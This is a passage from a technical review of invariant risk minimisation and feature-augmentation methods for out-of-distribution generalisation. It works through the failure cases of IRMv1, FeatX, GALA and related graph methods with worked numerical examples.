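Their example reduces ColoredMNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ equals Y except that it has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The invariant predictor is 0.8·X₁, because the expected label is 0.8 when X₁ = 1 and −0.8 when X₁ = −1.

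With squared error, IRMv1's constraint also allows the predictor in this table. For X₁ = −1, all the signs are reversed.

| Inputs | Prediction | Expected label, X₂ wrong 20% of the time | Expected label, X₂ wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

Full IRM rejects this predictor because the expected label for a given prediction differs between the environments. IRMv1 does not detect the difference because it allows only a single multiplier for all predictions. In both environments, the prediction is slightly too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. Rescaling would improve the prediction in one case and worsen it in the other, and the two effects cancel exactly. A more flexible classifier could correct each prediction separately.

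Among the predictors that satisfy the constraint, this one also has the lowest training error, so the exact form of IRMv1 selects it. Kamath and colleagues report the following losses, equal to half the mean squared error, including a test environment where X₂ is wrong 90% of the time:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
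| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an exact constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Increasing the penalty weight makes the result worse here, because the solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor towards one that relies even more on X₂. Collecting more environments of the same kind may not help either. The constraint is a linear function of how often X₂ is wrong, so a predictor that satisfies it at two error rates satisfies it at every rate. Adding any number of environments in which X₂ is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the predictor that IRMv1 returns.

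However, the failure affects only the model's confidence. All three predictors have the same sign as X₁, so they classify 90% of the test samples correctly. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of ColoredMNIST with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

Sampling error creates another difficulty. In a version with three environments, IRMv1 does find the invariant predictor. But when the error rates were changed by at most half a percentage point, to imitate the noise in a finite dataset, the only predictor found under the exact constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A finite penalty weight tolerates such noise, but there is no established rule for choosing the weight.

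Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the two-bit failure to the fact that IRM never compares environments directly. It checks each one against a common standard, namely that the expected label should equal the prediction. Under squared error, restricting the classifier to a single multiplier reduces this to

average of (prediction × Y) = average of (prediction²).

The right-hand side can differ between environments, so it is no longer a common standard. For the predictor in the table, both sides equal 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second.

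They propose instead requiring the left-hand side to be equal across environments. In the two-bit example, this forces the two predictions for X₁ = 1 to be the same, which removes X₂. For linear problems in general, it removes all the variant features if there are more environments than variant features and the averages of those features differ across environments in enough independent ways.

The repair assumes that the distribution of labels does not change between environments. It changes in Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, where the average of X₁ × Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The new constraint would therefore rule out X₁, which is the correct answer.

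### Nonlinear predictors that change outside the training data

A linear predictor applies the same rule everywhere, which is why each additional environment narrows the choice. A nonlinear predictor can follow one rule near the training data and another rule elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to build a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM in training but behaves like ERM in a sufficiently different environment:

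1. For each label in each training environment, draw a ball around the average variant features, large enough to contain almost all of those samples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

Suppose there are 100 variant dimensions, each with variance 1. A typical training sample lies about 10 units from its average. The theorem's bound implies that at most about ten samples in a million fall outside a ball of radius 14. Only those samples contribute to the gradient penalty, which shrinks with the square of their share of the data. On all other training data, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one.

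If the averages in a new environment are 20 units from every training average, a typical new sample lies about 22 units from the nearest training average, well outside the balls. The predictor then uses the ERM rule on almost every sample. If the relationship between the variant features and the label is also strongly reversed, then by the theorem the predictor's error rate is at least about 97%.

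The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training a neural network would produce it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies. But the training data provide almost no basis for choosing the true invariant predictor over this one. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed to distinguish the two grows exponentially with the number of variant dimensions. Collecting environments that cover the whole space of variant features could avoid the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary training should then work just as well.

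Kamath and colleagues show that stronger assumptions about how environments vary can rule out surprises of this kind. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 describes each environment. If the data distribution changes continuously with θ, a learner could observe every environment with θ below ¼ and still be wrong about the rest, because the distribution might start to change in a new way beyond that point. If the distribution is also an *analytic* function of θ, its behaviour over any small range determines its behaviour everywhere. When the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, almost any two environments are then enough for full IRM to identify the invariant predictors. Their proof for the IRMv1 constraint needs a whole range of environments. A learner with data from a few hospitals cannot check that the distribution varies analytically between them.

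### More than one invariant set

Even with unlimited data, several sets of variables can pass a test of invariance. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) characterises all such sets for the kind of test used in invariant causal prediction. If the way Y arises from its direct causes is the same in every environment, and the environments meet two further conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one.

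In the earlier version of the three-variable example with constant noise, if another variable W causes X₁, then the set {X₁, W} is invariant too, because W adds no information about Y once X₁ is known. Choosing between {X₁} and {X₁, W} makes little difference to prediction, since the best predictor from X₁ and W is the same as the best one from X₁ alone, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what causes Y.

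Failures of the two conditions are more serious:

- *The environments must expose every effect of Y.* In that example, the set {X₁, X₂} passed, but a predictor based on it would fail as soon as the equation for X₂ changed.
- *The environments must expose every direct cause of Y.* If only the equation for X₂ had changed, Y would have had the same distribution everywhere, and the empty set would have passed.

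Zhang and colleagues add the requirement, in their own model, that variant variables must not exactly compensate for an omitted cause. Conditions like this concern the process that produced the data, and Patel acknowledges that those that rule out such cancellations cannot be checked from data.

The invariant predictor with the lowest training error may not have the lowest worst-case loss, even when the training environments are enough to identify every invariance. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two variables, each of which predicts the label stably on its own, although the two together do not. The rules 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are both invariant. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, full IRM selects 0.3·X₂, but 0.3·X₁ has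 the lower worst-case loss.

Patel's simulations confirm that sets larger than the set of direct causes also pass the invariance test. With eight variables, three of them direct causes, the test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added one harmless variable to the causes. It accepted the direct causes and rejected every smaller set in only 38% of the simulated models with 500 samples, but in 88% with 2,000 samples.

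Invariance is most informative when the environments differ greatly, but the simulations also showed that their inputs may then hardly overlap, which leaves little to compare. In a linear simulation, two standard-looking tests with an intended error rate of 5% wrongly rejected the direct causes 49% and 100% of the time. The test that Patel adopted had an error rate of 6% to 9%.

### When the answer is identifiable but hard to compute

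Even when the data are enough to determine the invariant features, a learner may be unable to find them in a reasonable time. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a useful linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP. This holds even when the right set of features is identifiable and every non-invariant solution varies greatly between environments, so more diverse data would not remove the difficulty.

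Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single invariant direction and as few as two environments. Exhaustive search can succeed with a polynomial number of samples, but a fast algorithm that worked with the same number would also solve another search problem that they assume to be hard. That assumption is unproven, and they do not claim that it follows from better-known assumptions. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

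These are worst-case results. Fast methods can succeed when the data have helpful structure, for example when the variant features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments and the invariant features' correlations do not. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking for such structure before blaming the training algorithm.

### Replies that need fewer environments

Not every method needs more environments than variant dimensions. IRM uses only the relationship between the representation and the label. Two replies also use how the features are distributed among samples with the same label, and they prove stronger results by assuming more about that distribution.

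Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the linear version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. Their method, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs labelled +1 in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so any direction in which the averages differ must be variant. ISR-Mean removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

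ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM does. In the earlier example, the averages of z₁ and z₂ in two environments differ along only one direction. The combination 2z₁ + z₂ has an average of 2.5 in both, so ISR-Mean would keep it. ISR-Mean improves on IRM by making no assumption about variances and avoiding IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

ISR-Cov compares covariances instead, and two environments are enough. Let B be the matrix that maps the variant features into the observed input. Among samples with the same label, the difference between the covariance matrices of two environments is

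Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ.

The invariant features cancel, leaving every variant direction. In the example, the variances of z₁ and z₂ both change from 1 to 2 while the invariant feature's variance stays at 1, so ISR-Cov would correctly remove both variant features. IRM selected a variant combination on the same two environments.

This works because the model gives all the variant features the same variance within an environment, so a single change in variance between environments is enough to identify all of them. If only the variance of z₁ had changed, ISR-Cov would have treated z₂ as invariant. In simulations with five invariant and five variant dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor with more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two, provided that the variances differed between them.

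Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow each environment to have its own pattern of covariances among the variant features. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and works through them in rounds:

1. Take a new group of environments.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, are the same throughout the group.
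3. Discard everything else and repeat with the next group.

A variant combination may match within one group of environments by chance, but it is unlikely to match again in a new group. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining variant dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variant dimensions. With 1,024 variant dimensions, about ten rounds would be enough, though each round needs several environments. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, IRM can still fail unless the environments outnumber the variant dimensions. Ordinary training has the same weakness in some cases.

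The guarantee requires the covariance matrix in each environment to include an independent random component that affects all the variant dimensions. The rest of the matrix can follow any pattern, even one chosen to mislead the learner. Data from two hospitals that use the same model of camera might lack this random variation. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples, a linear mixture and a known number of invariant dimensions. For networks trained on digit images, Chen and colleagues expected the matching stage to miss the features that predict the label, so they tested related methods that match features and train the classifier at the same time.

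Both replies also define invariance differently from IRM. They require the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment among samples with the same label, whereas IRM requires the expected label given the features to be the same in every environment. In the original three-variable example, the variance of X₁ given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, while the variance of X₂ given Y is 1 in both. A method that matched distributions given the label would therefore keep X₂ and discard X₁, the cause of Y, whereas IRM would do the opposite.

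## How the variant features are found before they are augmented

Someone or something has to identify the variant features before a model can ignore them. Theorem 4.2, the guarantee for FeatX, takes the mask as given. If the mask selects the animal instead of the background, the theorem describes a network that ignores the animal.

### The variance score

FeatX learns its mask from a score for each feature:

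score = k₁ × (variance within a label) − k₂ × (variance within an environment).

FeatX computes the first variance by grouping the samples by label, regardless of environment, and averaging the feature's variance over the groups. It computes the second the same way, but groups the samples by environment, regardless of label. The mask selects every feature whose score exceeds a threshold T. Training adjusts k₁, k₂ and T along with the network.

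Li and colleagues reason that samples with the same label should have similar invariant features even if they come from different environments. A feature that varies widely among them is therefore probably variant. Samples from the same environment should have similar variant features, so a feature that varies widely among them is probably invariant.

This reasoning suits the coloured digit graphs that Gui and colleagues built, where each training environment has its own colour and colour is unrelated to the label. In a simplified version with one red and one green environment, a binary shape feature determines the label. Colour then has a variance of 0.25 within a label and zero within an environment, while shape has a variance of zero within a label and 0.25 within an environment. The scores are 0.25k₁ for colour and −0.25k₂ for shape, so colour ranks as more variant whenever the weights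 k₁ and k₂ are positive.

Li and colleagues ran their main tests of FeatX on five datasets of this kind, in which the test data contain new feature values. Gui and colleagues also provide a harder version of the digits, in which each of ten colours appears mostly with one digit in training but is unrelated to the digit at test time. In this version, colour varies little within a label and a lot within an environment, as an invariant feature would.

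### The score on ColoredMNIST

Li and colleagues do not apply the score to ColoredMNIST, but it is easy to calculate by hand. We can treat each image as two binary features, its colour and its shape (whether the digit is below 5). A binary feature that takes one of its values with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall.

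| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the label in the two environments | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
| Variance within a label | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| Variance within an environment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.1275k₁ − 0.25k₂ | 0.1875k₁ − 0.25k₂ |

For any positive k₁, shape scores higher than colour, so FeatX ranks the causal feature as the more variant one. Depending on T, the mask selects nothing, shape alone, or both features, but never colour alone. If it selects shape alone and the augmentation works as intended, the network can use only colour, which gives the right label 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test environment.

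The score is based on the assumption that invariant features vary less within a label than variant ones, but the 25% label noise in ColoredMNIST makes shape vary more than colour. For balanced binary features like these, the score ranks features by how well they predict the label in the pooled data, with the best predictor ranked as the most invariant. G-Splice relies on a similar assumption. Li and colleagues prove that it can extract the invariant part of a graph if that part corresponds one to one with the label, but label noise rules out such a correspondence.

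The environment labels are enough to rank the two features correctly if the score uses only the difference between environments. Colour's within-label variance is 0.1275, of which 0.125 is the average variance inside a single environment and 0.0025 comes from the difference between 80% and 90%. For shape, the two components are 0.1875 and zero. FeatX's score adds the components, so the larger one outweighs the smaller. Isolating the smaller one requires comparing environments, much as ISR-Mean does when it compares the average input for a given label.

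Training is unlikely to correct the mistake, because it adjusts k₁, k₂ and T to reduce the classification loss. If altering a feature removes all its information about the label, the best possible training accuracy is 85% when the mask selects nothing or only shape, 75% when it selects only colour, and 50% when it selects both. Even if k₁ could become negative and reverse the ranking, that would not reduce the loss. A validation environment with a different link between colour and label would expose the problem, but one is not always available.

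On the datasets that suit the score, the mask does help. Li and colleagues compared extrapolating only the selected features with extrapolating all of them, and found these test accuracies:

| Features altered | Coloured digits | University web pages | Coloured nodes in an artificial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.6% | 14.3% | 76.0% |
| All | 54.1% | 17.1% | 84.3% |
| Those the mask selects | 62.5% | 32.5% | 87.6% |

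Selection made the largest difference on the web pages, where the features are words and many of them help classify a page, but that result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about nine points. On the other two datasets, altering everything already gave most of the gain.

### Generated graphs that keep the wrong part

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that have no environment labels and must estimate the variant part of each graph as they train. Two such methods, DIR and GREA, split every graph into an estimated invariant part and an estimated variant part. They join the invariant part of one graph to the variant part of another and keep the first graph's label. This produces n² combinations from n graphs.

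The paper analyses the idea with *two-piece graphs*, a graph version of ColoredMNIST. Each graph consists of an invariant piece that matches the label 75% of the time and a variant piece that matches it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment. Suppose the method confuses the two pieces. It then keeps each graph's variant piece and label, and replaces the invariant piece with one from a randomly chosen graph. Both kinds of invariant piece are equally common overall, so the replacement matches the label only half the time, and the generated environment loses the true correlation. It keeps the misleading one, because the variant piece still matches the label 85% of the time.

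An estimate that is only partly wrong can also do harm. If the estimated invariant part includes some of the variant part, every new graph repeats the link between that variant fragment and the label. Generating more graphs does not help, because they all contain the same error.

In experiments with three classes, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly each piece was linked to the label. The table includes their proposed method, GALA.

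| Strength of the invariant and variant links | Ordinary training | GREA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 72.5% |

GREA improved on ordinary training when the invariant piece was the better predictor and did slightly worse when it was not. It scored below ordinary training on each of six datasets for predicting how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets.

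### Which differences the data must contain

Chen and colleagues then ask when any method could identify the invariant part. Their first condition, *variation sufficiency*, requires that each variant part's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant part's relation stays the same.

Without environment labels, that condition is not enough. Lin and colleagues showed that processes with different invariant features can produce the same pooled data. In Chen and colleagues' example, the invariant piece is wrong 20% of the time in every environment, while the variant piece is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. To exclude such cases, they add *variation consistency*, which requires the same kind of piece, invariant or variant, to be the better predictor in every training environment. Formally, the uncertainty about the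 invariant factor given the label must never equal the uncertainty about the variant factor given the label. They conclude that if either condition fails, no algorithm can reliably find the invariant piece in two-piece graphs.

Many methods go further and assume which piece is the better predictor. The ColoredMNIST calculation showed that FeatX's score in effect treats the better predictor as invariant. EIIL, which infers the environments from an ordinarily trained model, treats it as variant. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) tested EIIL on ColoredMNIST with different amounts of label noise. With more than 20% noise, colour predicted the label better than shape, and EIIL matched or beat IRM without using the given environments. Between 10% and 20%, it fell behind IRM but still beat ordinary training. Below 10%, shape was the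 better predictor, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well.

GALA is an attempt to handle both cases:

1. Train an ordinary network, called the assistant, on the pooled graphs.
2. Divide the graphs according to whether the assistant classifies them correctly.
3. Train another network to extract a piece of limited size from each graph and predict the label from it. Among graphs with the same label, the extracted pieces should share as much information as possible across the two groups.

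Suppose the task is to tell graphs containing a "house" shape from graphs containing a cycle, and most houses in the training data are attached to a grid. An assistant model that relies on the grid will classify house graphs correctly only when they contain a grid. The house graphs it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies have only the house in common, so GALA extracts the house.

On all six drug datasets, GALA had the highest average score of the methods compared, but it beat ordinary training by only about one to four points. On graphs made from ColoredMNIST, it scored 68.9%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training.

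Variation consistency does not resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues say it does. In both versions of that example, colour is the better predictor in every environment, and the reliability of the variant feature changes between environments, so both versions satisfy both conditions. Yet their pools are identical, so a method that uses only the pool must give the wrong answer for one of them. GALA's theorem avoids a contradiction by also assuming that the invariant part has a known size and that the assistant's errors divide the graphs into two groups whose dominant variant parts share no information, given the label. At least one of these extra assumptions must fail in one version of the example, and the pool cannot show which version.

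### Deleting the features instead

If the mask is correct and each variant feature is a separate input, deleting those inputs and training as usual is simpler, because a network cannot respond to a feature it never receives. Deletion does not require the conditions of Theorem 4.2, an unlimited supply of generated samples, or knowledge of each feature's range.

Deleting a feature also loses no information that full augmentation would keep. Once augmentation has made the feature uninformative about the label and the other features, the best predictor on the augmented data uses only the remaining features, so it is the same as the best predictor after deletion.

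On ColoredMNIST, ordinary training on grey images did better than IRM. The case for removing colour is even clearer on the artificial graph with coloured nodes, where FeatX scored 87.6%. The task is to identify each node's role in the graph's structure. Gui and colleagues created the dataset by adding colours to an existing one whose nodes all had the same features, so deleting the colours would restore the original problem. Li and colleagues do not report results with the colours deleted. They include a method that hides randomly chosen features during training, but it is as likely to hide useful features as variant ones.

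A method that deletes variant features can also try to learn which ones to delete. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes PrunE, which assigns each edge of a graph a probability of being kept. One penalty limits the share of edges that remain, typically to between 50% and 85%, and another pushes the lowest probabilities towards zero. The ordinary classification loss counteracts both penalties for edges that help to predict the label. PrunE therefore removes uninformative edges most easily, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that variant edges strongly linked to the label may remain.

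Yao et al. and Li et al. both used an artificial dataset in which each graph joins a base to a small motif that determines the label. They report the same average accuracies for ordinary training, which suggests that their set-ups were similar, but neither paper tests the other's method.

| Method | Test accuracy with new bases | Test accuracy with new graph sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 51.7% |
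| PrunE | 91.5% | 66.5% |
| G-Splice | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| G-Splice with a penalty on differences in loss | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Deletion did better than generation when the base was new but worse when the size was new. In principle, keeping only the motif would solve both problems. Yao and colleagues attribute PrunE's weaker result on size to larger and more complex irrelevant parts, which led it to keep too many edges. Size is a property of the whole graph, so deleting any single feature or edge can't remove it. G-Splice can instead generate graphs of many sizes to train the network on.

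### When no mask exists

Masks, including the one in FeatX, fail when the same inputs carry both variant and invariant information, as pixels do. In a coloured digit image, a red digit appears in the red channel and a green digit in the green channel. Deleting the red channel erases every red digit, and deleting both erases everything. Adding the two channels removes the colour and keeps the shape, but a mask cannot do this because it only selects inputs and does not combine them.

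If a correct mask exists, deleting the variant features achieves the same invariance as augmentation more directly. If the features are entangled, no mask is correct, and the knowledge a mask would have supplied must come from a known transformation or a trained generator. A generator may make the same mistake as GREA and preserve the wrong part.

The best argument for augmenting variant features instead of deleting them is that some are only partly misleading. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In one, the invariant features contain all the information in the inputs about the label. In the other, the variant features add useful information, although their relation to the label is unstable. Deleting them discards all of that information, but augmentation can remove just some of it. In the wildlife photographs,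 for example, deleting the background would remove both the location and the habitat, while targeted augmentation changes the location but usually keeps the habitat. This advantage depends on choosing the alteration carefully, and FeatX loses it if it spreads each selected feature over its whole range.

It is also often easier to specify a transformation than a feature. Suppose a lesion in a retinal photograph has a brightness of 40 and the tissue around it 60, while another clinic's brighter lamp gives 70 and 90. The useful signal is the difference of 20, which is lost if either measurement is deleted. Adding the same random number to both measurements simulates different lighting and preserves the difference. In this simple case, a user could also just subtract one measurement from the other. For changes in viewing angle or texture, writing a function that removes their effects and keeps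 everything else is much harder than producing altered images. Creager gives the example of robots and other agents that learn from images, whose designers vary textures, lighting and camera positions because they know that these do not affect the physical state.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, study a case where the transformation is provably safe although no fixed part of the input is irrelevant. The task is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its nodes. The tree leaves out an edge exactly when that edge is the heaviest on some cycle. Attaching a second graph through a single edge creates no new cycle through the original edges, so the correct answer for every original edge is unchanged. Attaching it through two edges creates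 such a cycle and can change the answer. No mask chosen in advance can capture whether the attached graph is relevant, because that depends on how many edges attach it to the original.

Training on the safe transformation also made the networks less sensitive to some changes that mattered. On graphs with 16 nodes, a standard network wrongly changed its answer after 2.91% of the single-edge attachments. Three kinds of invariance training reduced this to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. But the networks then responded to only 66.0% to 79.0% of two-edge attachments chosen because they changed the correct answer, down from 97.6%. Their response to changes in the original graph's own edge costs stayed near 99.5%, so a test using only those changes would have missed the problem.

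Dong and Qin found that this trade-off is avoidable in this task. They divided each graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any one node is removed, and ran the standard network on each block separately. This eliminated every observed error from single-edge attachments and preserved both accuracy and sensitivity, because a single-edge attachment adds new blocks without changing the existing ones. Building this property into the input worked better than training the network on altered samples, but it required a decomposition specific to the task.

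## Whether covering every value of a variant feature makes a predictor ignore it

A correct mask determines which features FeatX may alter. According to Theorem 4.2, a network trained on enough altered samples then ignores those features. The first half of the published proof is that FeatX can produce every value of the variant features, and the second is that a network that labels all the generated samples correctly cannot depend on them. Both halves have gaps, most of which can be closed with stronger assumptions, but the assumption that closes the most also makes comparing environments unnecessary.

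### Two classes on two axes

The theorem requires the training data to contain variant parts that span the space, but these may come from samples with different labels. FeatX only ever combines samples with the same label. Suppose there are two variant features, each with a range from 0 to 5, and the training data look like this:

| Label | Variant part in the first environment | Variant part in the second environment |
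|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2) come from different environments and span the plane, so the condition holds. Yet every sample that FeatX generates for label 0 has a variant part of the form (a, 0), and every one for label 1 has a variant part of the form (0, b). Wrapping does not change this, because it leaves zeros at zero. A network can label all of these samples correctly with the rule "label 1 if the second feature is larger than the first", which uses only variant features. That network would mislabel a sample from a new environment with label 0 and variant part (0, 3).

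The theorem is therefore false as stated. The error is in the first step of the proof, which combines two of the spanning samples even though their labels may differ.

Requiring a spanning set within every label, drawn from at least two environments, fixes the problem. With ten labels and 100 variant features, this takes at least 1,000 suitable samples instead of 100. The requirement also can't be met when a variant feature is always zero for one label. Such a feature is a very strong shortcut, so this excludes some of the cases where augmentation would be most useful. Exact zeros are common when features record which words appear on a page.

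### How far the arithmetic reaches

Even within one label, a single round of augmentation covers little. For one pair of samples, (1 + λ)x₁ − λ′x₂ covers the plane through x₁, x₂ and the origin. A thousand samples form at most 499,500 pairs, and the planes from all of them together have zero volume in a three-dimensional space. The proof avoids this limit by pairing generated samples with original ones over j − 1 rounds, where j is the number of variant features. But Li and colleagues' training objective draws both members of each pair from the original data. Adding the generated samples back to the pool would remove this mismatch.

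It would not be enough with the settings used in the experiments, where λ′ = λ, because the weights on the original samples still add to 1 after any number of rounds. Take the earlier variant parts (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three satisfy

x + y/2 + z = 1,

and so does everything FeatX can make from them before wrapping. The target (3, 4, 2) gives 7, so it is out of reach. In general, j samples produce at most a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space. One more sample off that hyperplane repairs this. Here (0, 0, 0) would do, although it adds nothing to the span.

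The experiments also used only positive values of λ, which never produce a value between the two samples. A second round of augmentation can. For example, starting from the values 0 and 1, λ = 2 gives −2, and pairing the original 0 with −2 at λ = 0.25 gives 0.5.

With the wrapping step, a line that leaves one side of the range re-enters at the other. By a theorem of Kronecker, a line in almost any direction eventually passes arbitrarily close to every point in the range. The earlier pair (1, 0) and (0, 2) is an exception, because its wrapped line closes on itself after a few crossings and never approaches (3, 4). If the second sample is (0, 2.03) instead, λ = λ′ = 67 gives (68, −136.01), which wraps to (3, 3.99).

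So a single pair can be enough, and the two samples need not come from different environments. The method relies instead on the feature's range, which the user has to supply. The experimental settings also suggest this. Suppose two samples differ by half of a feature's range. With the largest gamma distribution that Li and colleagues tried (shape 9, scale 2), the wrapped value is uniform over the range to within one part in a million, so it is practically independent of both samples. With the smallest, it still depends noticeably on them.

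A simpler method would draw each masked feature at random from its known range and keep the label. It needs no pairs or spanning set, and no environment labels beyond any used to find the mask. It also handles the two-axis example, because it replaces the zeros. FeatX approaches this method when its steps are large, except that a single λ moves all the features of a sample together.

### Near misses

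Li and colleagues argue that as the number of generated samples goes to infinity, "every data point" of the variant features "is reached at least once". But with continuous draws, the probability of drawing any particular point is zero. Suppose a word is present on one page (1) and absent from another (0). With λ = 0.7, FeatX computes 1.7, which wraps to 0.7, a value that never occurs on real pages because they contain only zeros and ones.

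The generated samples come arbitrarily close to every point, so the argument still works if the network's output cannot change too abruptly. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by a margin of at least 1 on each generated sample, and this margin changes by at most 20 per unit of distance. Then the network also predicts the correct label at every point less than 0.05 from a generated sample. Both bounds must hold as the number of samples grows, because a network that becomes steeper with more data could continue to make errors between samples.

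The number of samples needed is itself a problem, because it grows rapidly with the number of variant features. If each feature ranges from 0 to 5, a regular grid needs about 5,000 points to come within 0.05 of every combination of values for two features, and about 10²² for ten. The proof also describes a sample by a single node's features, whereas a graph neural network uses the features of the node's neighbours as well. If the network uses ten other nodes and each node has two variant features, it receives 22 variant numbers, and the samples have to cover their combinations.

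### When the labels are noisy

The second half of the proof assumes a network that labels every generated sample correctly. If two samples have the same invariant features but different labels, augmentation can produce nearly identical inputs with different labels, and no reasonable network can label them all correctly. The natural substitute is the best predictor on the generated data, but that predictor depends on how often each value of the variant feature occurs with each label.

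Take a digit's shape that matches the label 75% of the time, as in ColoredMNIST. Suppose the generated values of a variant feature cover the whole range for both labels, but fall in the upper half 80% of the time for label 1 and 20% of the time for label 0. When the shape indicates label 0 and the variant feature is in the upper half, the two labels have relative weights of

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for label 1, and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for label 0.

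The best prediction is label 1, with a probability of 57%. The variant feature still overrides the shape, even though every value has been covered. Giving the variant features the same distribution whatever the label and the invariant features are fixes this. Drawing their values at random from the range does so automatically.

*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) makes the same distinction for regression. It studies networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, with weights θ. When augmentation preserves the label, the squared error on augmented samples equals the error on each sample's average augmented features plus a penalty θᵀΛθ, where Λ is the covariance that augmentation adds to the features. Adding noise leaves the average unchanged, so the penalty shrinks the weight on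 a variant feature without removing it, as in the earlier formula 10/(11 + v). Redrawing the feature gives it the same average in every sample. If the feature enters the last layer directly, putting weight on it then adds a penalty without improving the fit, so with enough data the best weight is zero.

Covering every value of a variant feature can make a predictor ignore it only if the generated samples replace the originals, as they do in FeatX. Morisset and colleagues also allow a mixture of the losses on original and generated samples, but any share of original samples brings back some of the misleading correlation.

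### Invariant values that never occurred in training

The second half of the proof concerns only values of the invariant features that occur in the training data. A network could therefore ignore colour for all the handwriting it was trained on, but use it for every new style, without contradicting the proof.

Limiting the network's flexibility partly solves this problem. If such a network has learned to label randomly coloured 3s from many writers, standard statistical theory bounds its average error on randomly coloured 3s from new writers of the same kind. This bound is weaker than the theorem's conclusion because it allows colour to affect the network's predictions for a small share of digits. The bound no longer holds if the new writers differ systematically from the original ones, and further recolouring does not restore it.

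A predictor that ignores the variant features can also do worse in a new environment if the distribution of the invariant features changes. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) call a predictor *spurious-free* if f(X) = f(X_inv) almost everywhere, where X_inv is the invariant part of the input. They point out that its worst-case loss depends on the hardest invariant values, because a new environment may contain mostly those. Suppose a diagnosis depends on whether the patient smokes, and a spurious-free predictor is wrong for 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers. Its error is 14% in a hospital where 20% of patients smoke and 22% where 60% do.

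Comparing those two errors directly would suggest that the predictor relies on a variant feature. Wong and colleagues instead reweight the patients so that smokers make up the same share in both hospitals, and they prove that every spurious-free predictor then has equal risks. In linear regression, a predictor with equal risks is also spurious-free if there are more environments than variant dimensions and the reweighted environments differ in enough independent ways. Comparing the reweighted risks could therefore help check whether augmentation has worked, but it requires an estimate of how common each invariant value is in each environment.

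### What the proof would establish

Li and colleagues conclude that the prediction is statistically independent of the variant features. Their argument is about what happens to the output when only the variant features change, so it supports counterfactual invariance instead. Independence follows only if the invariant and variant features are themselves independent in the data, which is true of randomly redrawn training data but not of the earlier cow and camel photographs. Only the conclusion needs to change, and the corrected one is closer to what a user wants.

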